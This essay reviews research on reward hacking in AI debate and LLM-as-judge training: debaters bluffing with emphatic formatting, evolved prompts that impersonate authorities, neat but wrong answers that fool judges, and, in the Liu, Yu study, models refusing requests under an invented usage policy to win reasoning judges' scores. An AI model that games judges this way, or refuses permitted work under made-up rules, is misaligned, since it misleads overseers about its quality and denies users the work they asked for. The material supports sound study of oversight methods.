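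In principle, then, debate could produce more drift than training with no opponent. This assumes that b stays the same as the styles grow more extreme, which is doubtful. A speech already written entirely in capitals can't add more of them, and an opponent can tell the judge to ignore them. The difference between debate and training with no opponent is also smaller for algorithms that divide rewards by their standard deviation. With yes-or-no verdicts, when the judge accepts a lone model's answers 94% of the time, these algorithms still put about half as much pressure on the model as they did at 50%.

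### Two solutions and no argument

Kenton and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment close to this contest. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem, both written by the model in training, and asked which was better. The preferred solution earned 1 and the other earned 0. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one. Instead, the model hacked the judge faster than in the single-player baseline, even with the number of judgments matched between the two setups.

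The constant-sum rewards did not protect the judge from exploits, even though both solutions came from the same model in the same role and so shared any exploit about as evenly as possible. One likely reason is that many pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones. If a model solves 70% of problems and its attempts are independent, this is true of 58% of pairs, and the share is higher when some problems are easier than others. In such a pair, the judge has to choose based on something other than the final answer, and training reinforces whatever feature it uses.

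The researchers did not study these transcripts in detail, so the winning solutions may have differed in style or in something else. Still, the result suggests that a zero-sum reward does little by itself. Neither solution could point out mistakes in the other, as a critic could.

### Where the emphasis appeared in DeepMind's debates

With a critic, drift seems to have affected some turns much more than others. The table summarises what Kenton and colleagues saw late in training or, for the weakened judge, over the whole run.

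| | Standard judge, no opponent | Standard judge, critic | Weakened judge, critic and rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Comments in the voice of the judge or critic, authoritative claims, shortcuts | Shortcuts, and sometimes a claim that the problem is flawed | Much the same as with the standard judge |
| Critique | None | Skipped steps and quibbles, with bold type and emphatic wording when the limit was 150 words | Bluffs, with bold type and capitals |
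| Rebuttal | None | None | Bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic |

Contrary to the prediction, the proposer's first answers showed less hacking with an opponent than without one. The critiques and rebuttals fit the prediction better. In every format, the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language, so such an instruction evidently doesn't reduce b to zero.

For example, in the rebuttal defending a derivative, the proposer also claimed that the critic "misrepresents my argument" and called the critique baseless. The proposer's mathematics was correct and would have answered the critique without these accusations.

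With the weakened judge, critics bluffed in much the same way whether or not a rebuttal followed, so having the last word does not seem to explain the bluffing. The reason may be that the first answer is the only turn in which a debater can gain by solving the problem. A critic who faces a correct solution has no real error to report, and a proposer writing a rebuttal can no longer change its answer. When a debater cannot improve its case, the main thing left to learn is a more persuasive style.

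This evidence is descriptive. The researchers partly automated their reading of the transcripts, and they report no counts of emphatic language in debates to compare with the counts of impersonation without an opponent. The rebuttal prompt also told the proposer to try its hardest to argue against the critique, so some of the combative tone may predate training.

### Evolved debate strategies

Drift is easier to see when the style is written down as an instruction. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved prompts that told debaters how to argue, without changing the model's weights. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. Copies of a Qwen2.5 model debated questions about stories under different prompts, and another copy judged without seeing the story. The researchers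 ran four debates for each pair of prompts, so that each prompt was used to defend both answers in both speaking positions.

After every tournament, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of each family of prompts and had the model write new variants of the rest. As a control, they kept the worst half in one family of deliberately inept prompts. They repeated this for 20 generations.

The deception family began with five different instructions, among them "You lie" and "You invent data". By generation 20, the five examples that Reedi and colleagues print are nearly interchangeable. All five tell the debater to pose as a leading authority, cite its achievements and claim wide agreement. Their ratings had risen from 332–485 to 614–663. In one run, deception overtook rationality as the highest-rated family in the last two generations.

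Prompts also became longer and harder to read. In a run with the 72-billion-parameter model, the rationality prompts grew from about 10 words to more than 200. The debaters' speeches were limited to 150 words, so longer prompts didn't necessarily produce longer speeches. Reedi and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions may work better, but that judges' preference for length and models' tendency to lengthen text when rewriting it may also have contributed.

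Yet the more persuasive prompts also led to more accurate verdicts. In one run, a prompt's rating had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. The figure covers all seven families of prompts, and the inept family probably strengthens it by adding prompts that were bad at everything. Informative speeches also tend to do better when the judge can't see the story. Even so, the result shows that debaters can drift toward a manipulative style while verdicts improve.

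The study mainly compared rewarding a prompt for winning with rewarding a pair of prompts together when the judge chose the right answer. Prompts rewarded for winning lost less accuracy between training questions and new ones. The largest difference, 13.9 percentage points, came from the smallest model with only three training questions. With 100 questions, the differences were between 0.6 and 3.2 points, and for one of the three model sizes the reward for correct verdicts did better. Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only reward because it can encourage deception.

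### Playing against earlier versions

A debater that draws with its current copy may still beat an older one, so debates against older versions can reveal drift. In the model above with b = 2, a debater whose style has risen from 0 to 1 wins 88% of debates against its original version.

Kenton and colleagues tested for this drift by pairing proposers with critics from 5% of training earlier and later. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems levelled off about 40% of the way through training, around the time its win rate against those critics stopped improving. If the proposer had kept drifting toward a more persuasive style, later versions should have kept winning more often against the same critic after their accuracy stopped rising. The researchers also saw no clear sign of cycling, in which old strategies return.

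This is only modest evidence against continued drift in the first answers, because neighbouring versions can be too similar to tell apart. Suppose the style rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a run. Two versions 5% of the run apart then differ by 0.05, and the later one wins 52.5% of debates, which is easy to mistake for noise. Playing the last version against the first would detect drift more easily, but a large gap would also include any real improvement in mathematics.

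Hidden correct answers can help distinguish better mathematics from a style the judge rewards. If a later proposer persuades the same critic and judge more often than an earlier one did when its answer is wrong, better mathematics can't explain the gain. For a critic, the warning sign is that the judge rejects a growing share of correct proposals.

### Hidden answers and other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used hidden answers to audit a model that trained with no opponent. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou calls this self-play because one model does both jobs. The required answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many mistakes to exploit.

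After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the judge's reward, not the training algorithm, inflated the pass rate.

The wrong answers that fooled the judge were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. On average, they were shorter than the wrong answers it had accepted before training. A developer who searched for emphatic capitals or long, padded answers would have missed them.

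Many of the errors also fooled other judges. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted on 1,319 test problems in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The same model (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges unanimous | 44% | 55% |

Llama's rate rose by only 9 points, so some of what the model learned was specific to its own judge. But this was the mildest of three runs, and the unanimous panel's rate averaged 65% after training. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. A larger judge not used in training then accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

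The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When the same model could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time, and training opened a gap of only 9 points. Training opened no gap on factual questions that the model answered well from the start. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

### Judges that answer first

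Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one nearly eliminated the problem. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the proposed answer the whole time. When it was only told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72%. Zhou concludes that the judge had been able to check these answers but had anchored on what it was shown.

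A judge that answers each problem independently and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. When this kind of verdict was the reward, the rate of accepting wrong answers stayed at zero in a small audit, but the model's accuracy didn't improve.

This method needs a judge that can do the task. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems when it reasoned for itself, far more than the model it was judging. For programming problems, the researcher selected the judge's favourite of 16 attempts. Having the judge answer first reduced the inflation there for an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

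Judges in debate are usually weaker than that. DeepMind's judge could solve only about 67% of its problems unaided, so if its mistakes were unrelated to the proposer's, a rule that accepted only matching answers would reject about a third of the correct solutions. The rule would also prevent the debaters from teaching the judge anything. A less strict version could have the judge commit to an answer before the debate and then explain what changed its mind, but that would let persuasion influence the verdict again.

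Zhou's results bear on debate only indirectly, as the paper notes, because a critic might have exposed the mistakes. A competent critic should catch arithmetic errors in short solutions. But the results do show that different judges can share blind spots, and that optimisation can find them without visibly changing the style. A critic trained to win could look for the same kind of weakness by raising short, neat but wrong objections to correct solutions.

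### Judges that reason before scoring

A second judge may detect drift in some experiments but not others. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges learned from the larger model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring, while others gave a score straight away. Each judge then supplied the reward for training small language models, and gpt-oss-120b scored those models' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

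With judges that didn't reason, the reward kept rising while scores from the second judge, gpt-oss-120b, began to fall. This is the usual pattern, and the falling scores were a clear warning. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, so by that measure training had succeeded.

The transcripts showed that the models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it broke, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters used this trick to win about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. The researchers had seen manipulative answers in preliminary runs and had already added a rule against them to the prompt for gpt-oss-120b.

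Once trained, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers than in what the models learned from them. A judge's accuracy before models are optimised against it is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a source of reward.

The model in this study had no opponent either. A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the model was asked for a story and did not write one. It is unknown whether that would have swayed these judges, but this trick looks easier to expose than a slightly overconfident tone.

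When a second judge disagrees with the first, developers have good reason to investigate. Agreement is less informative, because Liu, Yu and colleagues showed how widely the same trick can work across models. Human readers are a useful further check, since anyone who asked for a story would notice that it was missing.

### If only the first answer is used

Developers who follow DeepMind's plan keep the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, where most of the visible drift occurred. For a mathematics problem, they can keep only the final number from that answer. An emphatic style then does no direct harm if the number is right.

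The case is weaker when the answer is itself a piece of writing, such as a research summary or advice. The tone then affects what readers believe, and developers can't separate it from the content. The first answer is also under pressure to persuade the judge, even if that pressure had milder effects in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues' accuracy figures cover only final answers, so they don't show whether the solutions became better reasoned or just better presented.

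The model also keeps whatever it learned as critic. It might exaggerate only when its prompt assigns it that role, or also when a user asks it to review a colleague's proof. The critics' bluffing apparently didn't spread to first answers, which is mildly reassuring, but a deployed model will receive many prompts other than the proposer's.

A fairly simple test would give the model the same ordinary requests before and after debate training, with no mention of a debate or a judge. Researchers could include work known to be correct for it to review, and count the faults it invents. They could also include questions it can't answer, to see whether it has become more confident. Repeating the test on a proposer trained against a critic with separate weights would show how much of any change came from learning to play the critic.
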